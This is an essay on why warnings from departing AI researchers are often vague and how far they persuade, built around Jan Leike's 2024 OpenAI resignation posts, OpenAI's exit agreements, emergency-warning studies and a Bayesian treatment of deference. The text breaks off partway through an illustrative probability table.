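# Vague warnings from AI company insiders bound by confidentiality: how far they persuade

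## What departing AI researchers said and what their contracts forbade

Researchers who leave artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes warn the public that their former employers neglect safety. Their contracts usually still forbid them to reveal what they saw at work, and some researchers' contracts have also forbidden any criticism of the company. The public then hears a serious accusation from someone well placed to make it, but gets few of the facts needed to check it. Much of the discussion of such warnings goes back to one week in May 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

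### Jan Leike's resignation

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the branch of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led its Superalignment team, which worked on aligning a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. In *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Leike said the team wanted to solve this problem within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI was committing 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured so far to the effort. Research on large AI models depends on compute, so such a promise matters to a research team about as much as a promise of money.

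Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever's farewell message was warm, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that is generally smarter than humans) "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike wrote, "I resigned." *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the speculation that followed. People wondered whether the company had forced the two out, or whether they were protesting against a secret and dangerous project. Another guess was that this was delayed fallout from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back.

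On Friday 17 May Leike gave a fuller account in a series of posts on X. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a day-by-day record that an observer kept on an online forum, reproduces the main passages. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He believed that the company should spend much more of its effort getting ready for the next generations of models, specifically on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. He was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to get these right. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months. It had sometimes struggled for compute, and the research had become harder and harder.

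His best-known line came near the end, where he wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ...". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also reported that he closed by urging OpenAI's employees to act with the gravity their work called for. Citing Bloomberg, they added that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into broader research.

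Leike made clear in his posts that he had left over a long-running disagreement about priorities, and that compute was part of it. He gave few other details. He did not say how much compute the team had asked for or received, or when anyone had turned a request down. He did not name a manager or a product, or describe any safety test the company had skipped or any danger it had found in a model and ignored. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly the next day, and the observer who kept the record thought they did not really say anything either.

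His remark about compute comes closest to a checkable fact. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* compared it with the 20% pledge and inferred that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise. Leike's remark is consistent with a broken promise, but also with a team that received its full share and needed more. OpenAI could also have kept to the letter of the pledge while its total compute grew, so that a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 became a small part of the whole. Telling these possibilities apart would require figures that were internal to OpenAI.

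Leike had run the work he was talking about, which made him about as credible a witness as the public could hope for. One question is how far, if at all, that credibility can make up for the missing content of his warning. On the day of his posts, Piper revealed in the news outlet Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it. A second question is whether that discovery was itself evidence, and of what. Answering either question requires knowing what the contracts forbade.

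### The confidentiality agreement

Departing OpenAI employees received two documents in the spring of 2024: a letter confirming the end of their employment, and a contract headed "General Release". In a general release the employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The version that OpenAI (2024) used covered claims over unpaid wages, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, among many others. It also contained several separate duties of silence, which press reports tended to run together as "the NDA". They do different things to a warning. (These are the terms of 2024. OpenAI has since dropped some of them.)

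A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to reveal an employer's non-public information, whether it is flattering or not. Nearly every technology company uses one, and the usual reason, to stop researchers from taking its methods to a competitor, is sound enough. OpenAI's version covered much more than methods. It applied to confidential information relating to the company's business, and its examples ranged from trade secrets, computer programs and data to "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". The employee promised to keep all of this in confidence "at all times" and not to disclose it, "or anything relating to it", without the chief operating officer's prior written consent.

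That definition covers almost any detail missing from Leike's posts that would turn "safety has taken a backseat" into a claim others could examine, unless the company had already made it public. The compute a safety team received would be a matter of operational procedure or practice, and the number of people working on a problem is staffing. A decision to ship a product before its tests were complete is a practice, and perhaps a policy.

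This duty of confidentiality also did not depend on the General Release. OpenAI's employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and the release repeated and extended it, and confirmed that the earlier agreement remained in full force. Someone who refused to sign anything on leaving was therefore still under an NDA. The release allowed former employees to give information to state and federal agencies, but made no similar exception for journalists or the public.

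### The non-disparagement clause

A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the employer, even using public facts. In OpenAI's release, the employee agreed to refrain from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. Defamation and libel are already unlawful, so only the words "disparaging" and "derogatory" added restrictions. The clause made no exception for true statements. It had no end date, which is why Piper described it as a lifetime ban. It also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, equity holders, affiliates and attorneys, so a harsh remark about a single executive could breach it.

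The ban covered only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A former employee could argue that a warning about safety was meant to protect the public, and that harm to the company's reputation was a side effect. Disputes under the release went to private arbitration in San Francisco, and an arbitrator might not accept that argument. The ban also had exceptions for valid orders from courts and agencies, and for rights that no contract can take away, such as the right of employees under US labour law to act together over their working conditions.

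The same paragraph opened with a promise whose meaning is disputed. The employee agreed "not to interfere with OpenAI's relationship with" current or prospective employees, founders, suppliers, vendors and investors, among others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the weeks after Piper's first report, took this to cover almost anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been subject to one of these agreements, interpreted it much more narrowly. He said it was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and that the post's interpretation was badly wrong. The post's writers replied that they were not lawyers and were not confident that he was wrong, but that what they had since read about "interference" in contracts still seemed to favour a broad meaning.

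The disagreement matters less for public warnings than for private advice, because the next sentence of the contract banned disparaging statements and would cover an open accusation on either reading. Suppose a former employee privately advises a graduate not to take a job at OpenAI, without criticizing anyone. On the broad reading, that would interfere with a relationship with a prospective employee, but on Hilton's reading it would do so only if the adviser were recruiting for a rival.

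### The secrecy term and the threat to vested equity

Another paragraph required the employee to keep the terms of the release "completely confidential" "now and forever". The employee could show them only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, defined as spouse, domestic partner, parents and children, and was liable if any of these people disclosed the terms. A "gag clause" is a non-disparagement clause, with or without a secrecy term like this one.

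Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. The text protected only its "terms and monetary settlement amount", but nobody could say "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" without disclosing a term. In 2024 OpenAI released one person, who had worked there in 2017, from his non-disparagement promise. He wanted to say so publicly, but noticed he was still bound not to reveal that the promise had ever existed. He asked the company's human resources department for permission and said nothing until he got it, and he wondered how many others were in the same position.

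People signed to keep their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. Technology workers treat this equity as pay they have received, and at OpenAI it often made up most of what they expected to earn. Under the letter, departing employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release itself lapsed unless the employee signed within seven days. In return for all the promises above, employees received only the right to keep units they had already earned. If OpenAI later proved a breach, it could recover the equity, its legal fees and any damages it had suffered.

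In a second report, on 22 May, Vox showed how OpenAI had applied these terms. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, a company representative replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity". Another former employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI is a private company, so its units do not trade on a stock exchange, and in practice holders cash them out through tender offers, which are sales arranged by the company. Someone excluded from these offers might own units worth millions on paper and be unable to sell them. The holding company's founding documents gave it sole discretion over who could sell.

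OpenAI had been asking departing employees since at least 2017 to promise not to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The threat to their equity came later, in 2019, according to the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no known case contradicts this. But the threat could still keep people quiet, because those deciding whether to sign couldn't know whether OpenAI would carry it out.

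### What each restriction removes

To see how the terms combine, suppose a researcher leaves a company and wants to say, "In March the company released its Heron model nine days before the safety team had finished testing it, and that was reckless." Assume the public knows about the March release but not about the state of the testing.

| Restrictions on the speaker | What the speaker can still say |
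|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence |
| NDA only | "The company has been reckless about safety." |
| Non-disparagement clause only | "In March the company released Heron nine days before the safety team had finished testing it." |
| Both | "In March the company released Heron. I have since left." |
| Both, and a secrecy term | The same, with no explanation of why there is nothing more |

The NDA stops departing researchers from disclosing confidential facts, but they can still criticize the company. The non-disparagement clause forbids that criticism. On a generous reading it still allows factual statements, though a company's lawyers might well argue that a seriously damaging fact is itself derogatory. The threat to equity doesn't forbid anything further, but it means researchers could lose their equity if they say what the other terms prohibit.

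Leike's posts resemble the second row. They contain a lot of criticism and almost no internal facts, as one would expect from someone who was keeping an NDA and had either not signed the non-disparagement clause or decided to ignore it. He did not say which in the posts. He wrote them within days of leaving, and the standard release gave people seven days to sign, so he may not have signed it yet.

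Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should control AI, and resigned two years later. He refused to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. TIME put the equity he risked losing at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He expected to lose it, but OpenAI later said it would not cancel the equity of people who had refused to sign.

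His refusal freed him only from the gag clause. As he pointed out himself, he was still bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted on joining. His comments to Piper in May 2024 show the effect. He said he had hoped that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it came closer to AGI, but it had slowly become clear to many people inside that this would not happen, and he had gradually lost trust in the leadership. This is a severe judgement from a named person, but it contains no more checkable detail than Leike's. Three months later he gave a number, telling Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left within several months. Outsiders could partly work this out from public departures, and they learned little from it about what those who left had seen.

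### Pressures outside the exit agreement

Contracts are only some of what keeps insiders quiet, and one former employee has argued that the gag clause was not even the main part. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She signed the release. Writing under her own name in 2024, she named what she thought were the biggest forces against more safety-related criticism of AI companies, and she listed them in this order:

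1. Confidentiality agreements.
2. The companies' informal power, which has no basis in any contract.
3. The wish to be a researcher and neutral expert, and not an advocate.

She puts confidentiality first because, in her view, an NDA already prohibits any criticism based on what the critic observed inside the company. The non-disparagement clause therefore matters only for criticism based on public information. If she is right, lifting that clause still doesn't allow insiders to disclose what they observed.

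The argument is right about details, but it overlooks bare judgements. A statement such as "the company has been reckless about safety" may rest entirely on what the speaker saw inside and still disclose almost nothing. A non-disparagement clause would forbid it, while an NDA usually would not, although a very strict reader could invoke the ban on disclosing "anything relating to" confidential information. The non-disparagement clause therefore most restricted the kind of warning that Leike and Kokotajlo gave, which stated a judgement without details. Lifting the clause should produce more of these warnings without making them much more specific.

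Barnes used the term informal power for the things a company can do to someone it has come to dislike. In mild cases, its staff become a little less keen to collaborate on research with that person, or apply confidentiality rules to them more strictly. In severe cases, the company fires the critic's friends, makes their work harder, or lies to its employees about the critic's conduct. Barnes's own work depends on the companies' cooperation, because METR can examine a company's unreleased models only with its permission. She wrote elsewhere that the companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside testing more than METR's own capacity did. She therefore has reason to stay on good terms with all of them, whatever she has signed.

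People who want to stay neutral can hold back criticism without any pressure from the company. Hilton made a similar point about former OpenAI employees who now work in government or safety testing. They avoid disparaging any one company because they do not want to look partisan, and the gag clause may have added little to that reluctance. He also thought that most people do not want their names attached to a controversy and have no great desire to attack a former employer.

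Barnes's list has limits as evidence, because she was recalling her own motives some time after the event and her case was unusual. She had sold all her equity the year before to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and she was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take it back. As far as she could remember, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and lawyers later told her that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable. She thought that signing did influence her, because she wanted to be known as someone who abides by what she signs, so that companies would trust her with confidential information.

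Others clearly did fear for their money. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure to sign, and those its reporter spoke to remained nervous about retaliation even after the company's first apology. Hilton argued that enforcing such an agreement would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its effect depended on how restricted each person felt, and that some may never have noticed the clause among the others. Other insiders may well order the items on Barnes's list differently, but the logic behind the first item does not depend on her memory or circumstances, and Kokotajlo's experience supports it.

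Equity can also discourage a former employee from speaking, even if no clause mentions speech. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho in July. He was trying not to think about his vested OpenAI equity, which he could not yet sell and which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He worried about what would happen to the money. But anyone who holds such equity stands to lose money if a warning damages the company, and changing the exit papers would not remove that financial interest.

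### The terms after May 2024

OpenAI backed down soon after the papers became public. By 22 May it had announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. It was also releasing former employees from the clauses they had signed, except where OpenAI had promised not to disparage the employee in return. It repeated that it would not take away vested equity.

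OpenAI released former employees on different terms. Some people who had worked there after 2019 received an email saying that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Barnes's email released her from her promises not to disparage OpenAI and not to recruit its staff, but left the rest of the agreement in force. She noted that the email's legal status was unclear, because the agreement could be changed only in a writing signed by both sides. Piper, who had stayed in touch with many former employees, was still quite confident that OpenAI had widely withdrawn the non-disparagement clause. The exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever, and some early leavers who had to write in and ask to be released.

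Researchers who left OpenAI after May 2024 did so under different standard terms, so the earlier non-disparagement clause cannot explain why some of their warnings are vague. The NDA can, because OpenAI's announcement covered only disparagement and equity and left in place the duty to keep policies, staffing and practices confidential. In June 2024, a former employee whom OpenAI had released from the non-disparagement clause could publicly call the company reckless but still could not say which test it had left unfinished.

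## What makes a warning vague

People who call a warning like Leike's "vague" may mean any of four faults, and an NDA explains only some of them. Distinguishing specificity from verifiability helps to separate these faults. A warning is specific to the extent that it says what happened, when, to which system, who was responsible and what people should do about it. It is verifiable if someone other than the speaker could check it.

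### Four defects

A general warning doesn't name a particular event. "The company neglects safety" could refer to many decisions or to the mood of a few meetings. But a general claim can still be clear. "The company has never finished a safety test before a release" covers every release, and one test finished before a release would refute it.

A claim is vague in the strict, philosophical sense when it has no clear boundary. The usual example is a heap of sand, because nobody can say how many grains make one. Leike's "backseat" is vague in this sense. Suppose OpenAI's files showed that 8% of its researchers worked on safety and that it had delayed one launch in ten for further tests. One reader would say that safety was plainly in the back seat, and another that it was about where it belonged, though they agreed on every fact. More disclosure doesn't make the claim less vague. The speaker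 has to draw the line, for example by saying that a company so close to AGI should have a fifth of its researchers on safety.

A claim can also be specific but unverifiable. The imaginary sentence about the Heron model gives an event, a date and a number, but if only internal records show when the testing ended, outsiders have to take the speaker's word for the nine days. Even so, a specific claim has an advantage over a general one because denying it is riskier for the company. A colleague or a leaked document may later contradict the denial.

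The last defect is a lack of instruction. Someone can believe every word of a warning and still not know what to do next. A legislator who hears that safety has taken a back seat hasn't learned which rule to write, and a customer hasn't learned whether to stop using ChatGPT.

An NDA explains well why a warning is general and unverifiable, since it protects the details and documents that would make the warning specific and checkable. It explains much less well why a warning sets no standard and proposes no action. A researcher can say how much testing would be enough, or recommend a law, without revealing anything about a former employer. The NDA is a poor excuse for a warning that does neither, though the speaker may not know the answer or may think that policy is someone else's job.

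### Leike's posts line by line

The table lists what each main passage of Leike's posts gives for each part of specificity, with an added column for verifiability. A dash means he gave nothing.

| Passage | What happened | When | Which system | Who was responsible | What to do | Could internal records settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He disagreed with the leadership about core priorities | A dispute that reached a breaking point | For quite some time | – | The leadership, as a group | – | Partly |
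| OpenAI should do more on security, monitoring and other listed problems | – | – | The next generations of models | OpenAI | Put much more effort into the listed problems | No |
| OpenAI is not on course to get these right | – | – | The same | OpenAI | – | No |
| His team was "sailing against the wind" | – | The past few months | – | – | – | No |
| His team sometimes struggled for compute | A shortage | The past few months | – | – | – | Largely |
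| Safety took a "backseat to shiny products" | A shift in priorities | The past years | "Products", unnamed | OpenAI, by implication | – | Partly |
| Employees should act with the gravity their work calls for | – | – | – | – | Take the work more seriously | No |

Most of the table is blank or nearly so, but the posts were not uniformly vague. Leike listed eight areas where he wanted more work, a fairly definite agenda, though he did not say how much more would satisfy him. He also gave rough dates for most of his complaints about the past. The column for what to do is the emptiest, because five of the seven passages recommend nothing.

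Leike's loose wording was misread almost at once. He wanted more of the company's "bandwidth" to go to preparing for the next models, and in a technology company that word usually means attention or effort. The Decoder reported that he wanted more "computing bandwidth", which turned a remark about priorities into a second complaint about compute.

His actual complaint about compute is the best line in the table, although "struggling" is somewhat vague. A company has to ration compute, so somebody could compare how much the team requested with how much it received. Other members of the team would also know, and people with inside knowledge later supported him.

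Whether OpenAI broke its promise of 20% is harder to settle, even with all the figures. OpenAI announced the 20% together with the new Superalignment team, and most people thought it was for that team. The company later said it had always meant the figure to cover safety work across the whole company, over several years. Because the promise itself was vague, Leike could not have removed the vagueness by being more precise.

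### Three reasons for an insider to be vague

The obvious explanation for a vague warning is that the speaker's contract forbids the details. On this account, the speaker knows of a particular test, refusal or incident and would describe it if that were lawful.

A warning may also be vague because there is no incident to describe. People who work somewhere for years form a judgement from many small things, such as which questions are taken seriously and whose deadlines slip. That judgement may be well founded even if no single episode would impress an outsider. Kokotajlo's account of gradually losing trust in OpenAI's leadership sounds like this, and so does Leike's description of disagreeing for "quite some time". In such cases the general statement is the whole message, and a listener who infers a terrible secret from it goes beyond the evidence.

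Or vagueness may suit the speaker. A charge with no details is hard to refute, and readers tend to fill it in with whatever they already fear. It also lets the speaker avoid a quarrel with named people. The motive may be respectable: someone may want to protect former colleagues, or to keep the goodwill of companies whose cooperation they need, the pressure Barnes described. Still, readers may not be able to tell from the wording whether the speaker is being kind or has a weak case.

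The best way to tell these explanations apart is to see what the person says once the NDA no longer restricts them. OpenAI's releases of May 2024 lifted only the ban on criticism, so they don't count against a former employee who still gave little detail afterwards. Better tests are what the person says in sworn testimony, in a report to a government agency (which OpenAI's agreement allowed), or after the company itself has published the facts in question.

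If a confidentiality agreement kept a warning vague, the insider should give details once free to speak, and those details should be about as serious as the warning implied. An insider whose warning rested on a general judgement will offer many minor examples and will probably admit that none of them is decisive. One who found vagueness convenient will stay vague or give details much less serious than the warning.

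There are also signs to look for before any release. An NDA restricts only what is not public, so a speaker held back by an NDA alone should be precise about everything else, including the company's published policies, the products already on sale and the remedy. If the speaker is vague about public matters too, that suggests one of the other explanations. Listeners can also ask whether a particular incident lies behind the warning. A cautious lawyer might advise the speaker against answering "yes", but answering "no" carries no risk and is informative.

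Colleagues' opinions are a further check on a warning, particularly when it is a general judgement. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, from June 2024, observed that most employees seemed content under Altman's restored leadership and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after. Many of those employees would have known nothing about the safety team's work, and they had money at stake. But their opinion is still relevant when a warning rests on the general atmosphere of the workplace, which they experienced too. It is less relevant when the warning rests on a hidden event, which they might never have heard of.

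None of these tests is conclusive. A speaker released from confidentiality may still fear retaliation or may have forgotten the details, and warnings are often vague for more than one reason. The first two explanations probably both apply to Leike's posts. The passage on compute reads like a summary of facts he could have given in numbers, while the passage on culture reads like a judgement. He also had a principled reason for discretion, since confidentiality was one of the eight things he wanted OpenAI to take more seriously. His silence about internal details would therefore be a little less surprising even without a contract.

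### Evidence from emergency warnings

Researchers have studied the effect of detail most thoroughly in warnings of floods, storms, eruptions and accidents. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a report for the US government's emergency agency, reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them. It concluded that the message itself is among the most important influences on whether people protect themselves, and that it should cover the hazard, its location, the time available, what to do, and who is giving the warning.

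Their examples match the defects above rather well. They think a warning that a dam may break should also give the height and speed of the water and the area it will reach, so that people can see why the recommended action makes sense. "Get to high ground" sets no clear boundary, because people differ on what counts as high. They suggest "ground higher than the top of City Hall" instead.

Mileti and Sorensen also rejected the idea that a warning should be short. People who have just heard of a serious danger want to know more, and they fill any gaps in the message from friends, relatives, rumours and their own prejudices. The speculation that followed Leike's two-word announcement fits this pattern.

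A catalogue of earlier findings at the back of the review lists 25 references that connect a warning's specificity with people taking protective action, and 12 that connect it with people believing the warning. The catalogue records conflicting findings on some other factors, such as age, but no contrary finding on specificity. Two references also link specific warnings with more "confirmation", meaning that people checked what they had heard against another source, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a warning to lead to an investigation.

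The evidence is weaker than it looks. The researcher Perry wrote or co-wrote seven of the 12 works on belief, so they are far from 12 independent findings. The catalogued findings are also correlations, mostly from real disasters, and the studies vary widely in quality, according to the review. Officials can usually say more about a flood when it is close and large, and people living beside a rising river may leave because they can see it. Some of the apparent effect of detail could therefore be an effect of obvious danger.

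Newer work has not replaced this research. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) still began its summary of what is known about public response with research from the 1970s to the 1990s before turning to later studies. Sutton and colleagues (2018) wrote that there was plenty of research on warnings in general, but that little of it covered how to write an effective tsunami message. That gap is a reason to be careful about applying the general findings to AI companies.

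Residents below a failing dam can leave and have hours to decide, but someone who hears that an AI company is careless can't evacuate, and any danger may take years to arrive. The finding about instruction is the most likely to carry over to AI warnings, because people who cannot act on a warning have little reason to keep thinking about it. Legislators, journalists and job applicants can act, but each would need a different instruction.

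One piece of advice in the review does fit insiders closely. A warning can still be specific when some facts are missing. In one example, officials say that they do not know which buildings an earthquake will leave standing, but that most people will be safer if they go home now. They state exactly what they do not know and are definite about everything else. A warning from an insider bound to secrecy also has facts missing, although the insider knows them and cannot share them.

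Mileti and Sorensen warn that people who suspect they are not getting the whole truth may disbelieve the message or its source. A researcher under an NDA is not telling the whole truth. Whether people hold this against the researcher probably depends on whether they know about the NDA.

### Trivial details and concrete words

Experiments allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can change only the detail. In *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, Bell describes an experiment that he and the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus published in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which the prosecution's eyewitness said the defendant was the culprit and the defence's eyewitness said he was not. Both had seen the culprit drop some things in a shop. In one version the defence witness recalled only "a few store items", and in the other "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet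 Pepsi".

The sweets and the drink had no bearing on who committed the crime. Some students read that the prosecution's witness could not remember these items. Of those students, 47% voted to convict when the defence witness was unspecific, and 6% did when she named the items. They seem to have reasoned that a witness who remembered the Milk Duds would also remember the criminal's face. When nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the items, whether the defence witness named them had no statistically significant effect.

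So the detail worked only when the opponent visibly lacked it. This suggests that an insider's specific accusation would do the most damage when the company has to answer it and cannot match its detail. Leike gave few details in his posts, and Altman and Brockman answered in equally general terms, so onlookers could not judge the two sides by who gave more detail.

I would be wrong to lean on a mock trial very far, however, and the later record is mixed.

 

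Bell reports that four studies he and a colleague published in 1994 found no significant effect of minor details on how honest people judged a speaker to be. Detail may do more to make a witness's memory seem reliable than to make the witness seem honest. With AI insiders, people usually dispute honesty and judgement, and hardly anyone doubts Leike's memory of his job.

Another line of research asked whether the wording alone matters. In 2010 the psychologists Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people were more inclined to believe a statement in concrete language than the same statement in abstract language. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated their first experiment with about five times as many people. Participants rated trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Some read that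 "the poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", and others that the play "is by" Dickens. (The real author was Lessing, and the researchers chose facts that few people would know.)

The original experiment, with 46 participants, found an effect of 0.48, which is the average difference between a person's ratings of the two kinds of statement, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Henderson and colleagues found effects of 0.08 among 246 students in Britain and the United States and 0.11 among 220 people online. Both results are compatible with no effect, and the studies were large enough that they would very likely have detected an effect half the size of the original. Concrete wording therefore seems to make a statement only slightly more believable, if at all.

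This failure weakens the case that an insider could make up for missing facts with livelier verbs. Rewriting "safety has taken a backseat" as "managers shoved safety aside" adds force but no information, and the experiments give little reason to expect that more people would believe it. The failure is only weak evidence against specificity, because the two sentences about Dickens contain the same information.

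Abstract language may even persuade better in some settings. According to *Want to convince?* (2010), a press release on consumer research by Schellekens, Verlegh and Smidts, abstract messages about a product had a stronger effect on people's intention to buy it. The researchers recommended abstract language to anyone who wants to convince others of the consequences of a purchase or of following advice. Product recommendations differ greatly from accusations against an employer, but the result might carry over because a general statement applies to more than one event. "They rushed the Heron tests" describes one bad month, while "they don't take testing seriously" also indicates what to expect next time. An insider who is concerned about a pattern therefore conveys less by reducing it to a single example.

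### When detail misleads

Evidence is persuasive if it changes people's beliefs, and probative if it ought to. The Milk Duds were persuasive without being probative. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which witnesses who identified the culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details than the others, perhaps because they had been looking at the face and not at the surroundings. Jurors who treat such details as a sign of a reliable identification may therefore be putting more trust in the witnesses who are less likely to be right.

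An insider's warning can also seem stronger than it is. A former employee who describes the meeting room, the slides and the manager's tone of voice will sound well informed, but anyone who worked in the building could describe them, whether or not the accusation was true. The number of days between a release and the end of its tests would bear directly on the accusation, and a second person with access to the records could confirm it. But an NDA is most likely to forbid that kind of detail, often leaving only descriptions of the setting.

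Details can also be wrong, and a small error may lead people to dismiss a true warning. Mileti and Sorensen give the example of an official who calls Broad Street "Board" Street. Everyone in town can correct the slip, but they may still conclude that the rest of the message is unreliable. Mileti and Sorensen offer this as advice and do not report testing it, though it is plausible.

Each added detail raises the risk of a mistake. Suppose an honest former employee, writing from memory, gets each detail right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. An account with ten details has only about a 60% chance of being free of mistakes (0.95¹⁰). The company can check the account against its records, while the former employee usually had to leave the documents behind. If one date is wrong, a company that wants to discredit the whole account can publicly correct that date and say nothing about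 the other nine details.

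## How far a speaker's credibility can replace details

An insider who cannot give details, or is afraid of getting one wrong, has to ask the public to take their word for it. People often accept such requests. If a doctor warns her brother against a certain hospital and says patient confidentiality stops her from explaining, he has only her judgement to go on, but he would probably still choose another hospital. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting someone else's conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it. Whether the public should defer to a departing AI researcher in the same way depends on source credibility, which is listeners' judgement of the speaker's competence and honesty.

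### The case for deferring to an insider

The argument for deference has four premises:

1. The insider has seen evidence about the company that the public cannot see.
2. The insider knows enough to interpret it.
3. The insider is honestly reporting what they concluded.
4. The public has no better source.

If all four hold, a member of the public should adopt the insider's conclusion, even without hearing the reasons behind it.

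Leike's warning meets these conditions about as well as any warning could. As head of his team, he knew how much compute it had asked for and received, and as an alignment specialist, he could judge whether a shortage was serious enough to threaten the research. Giving up a senior post was also a sign of sincerity, though Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity was a stronger one.

The case for trusting a vague warning like Leike's depends mostly on there being no better source. OpenAI's executives know more than any one researcher, but they have the most to lose by admitting a failing. Journalists depend largely on insiders for their information. A reader who sets the warning aside is still relying on their own impression of the company, which rests on much less evidence than Leike had. Someone who insists on hearing the reasons first will in practice ignore every insider who keeps an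 NDA, including those who are right.

This is a good answer to people who think a claim without evidence deserves no weight, but it is much less helpful for deciding how much weight to give such a claim.

Insiders disagree, which makes it difficult to defer to them. Many of the people who stayed at OpenAI had inside access too, and some of its executives saw far more of the company than Leike did. If they thought its safety work was adequate, the argument for deference supports contradictory conclusions. Its defenders can reply that people who stay have salaries and equity to protect. That may well be true, but outsiders have to judge those motives for themselves, so they are no longer simply deferring.

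The public also hears from an unrepresentative group of insiders. Suppose 100 people know a company's safety work well, and five of them think it reckless. Those five are the most likely to resign and post about it, so a newspaper reader could hear only from them.

Experts outside the companies don't agree either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a report on a survey of AI experts, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. These estimates concern AI in general, not the conduct of one company, but they show that expertise does not guarantee agreement. The survey also found that many experts with great skill in machine learning had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the ideas were the least concerned. This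 could count in Leike's favour, since he knew those ideas very well, but people who are already worried are more likely to study safety, so the concern may have come first.

Insiders also may not know much about the company outside their own team. Leike knew that his team was short of compute, but to conclude that OpenAI was neglecting safety, he also had to know what its other safety teams were getting. The head of a team would know a fair amount about this. A junior researcher might know almost nothing about another group's tests, yet reporters would call both of them insiders.

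Technical skill also doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Leike witnessed his team's struggle for compute, but his statement that OpenAI was not on course to get its preparations right was a prediction. It depended on future models and budgets, and on how the company would behave under pressure. Alignment researchers get little practice at such predictions because the outcomes take years to arrive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also cites a very large survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked researchers when AI would exceed human performance. The median answer was 2061, but a tenth said 2026. Because these answers are 35 years apart, many highly skilled people must be badly wrong.

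The doctor and her brother agree about what a hospital is for, but an insider and the public may disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for useful products. An insider who calls a company reckless is partly reporting what it does and partly applying their own view of acceptable risk. They know far more than other citizens about what the company does, but have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should accept.

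Even given these objections, Leike's credibility is reason enough to believe that he saw things that troubled him, but it is a much weaker reason to accept his estimate of how bad they were.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

The prior, P(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the overall probability of seeing it. Dividing by P(e) makes the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 100%. The result is the posterior, P(h | e), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to work out how much an argument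 should convince someone, given what it says and who is making it.

Suppose a respected safety researcher resigns and gives a vague warning about a company. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What is going on at the company | Prior | Probability of a vague warning | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious failing | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 24% |
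| An ordinary dispute over priorities | 40% | 0.4 | 0.160 | 65% |
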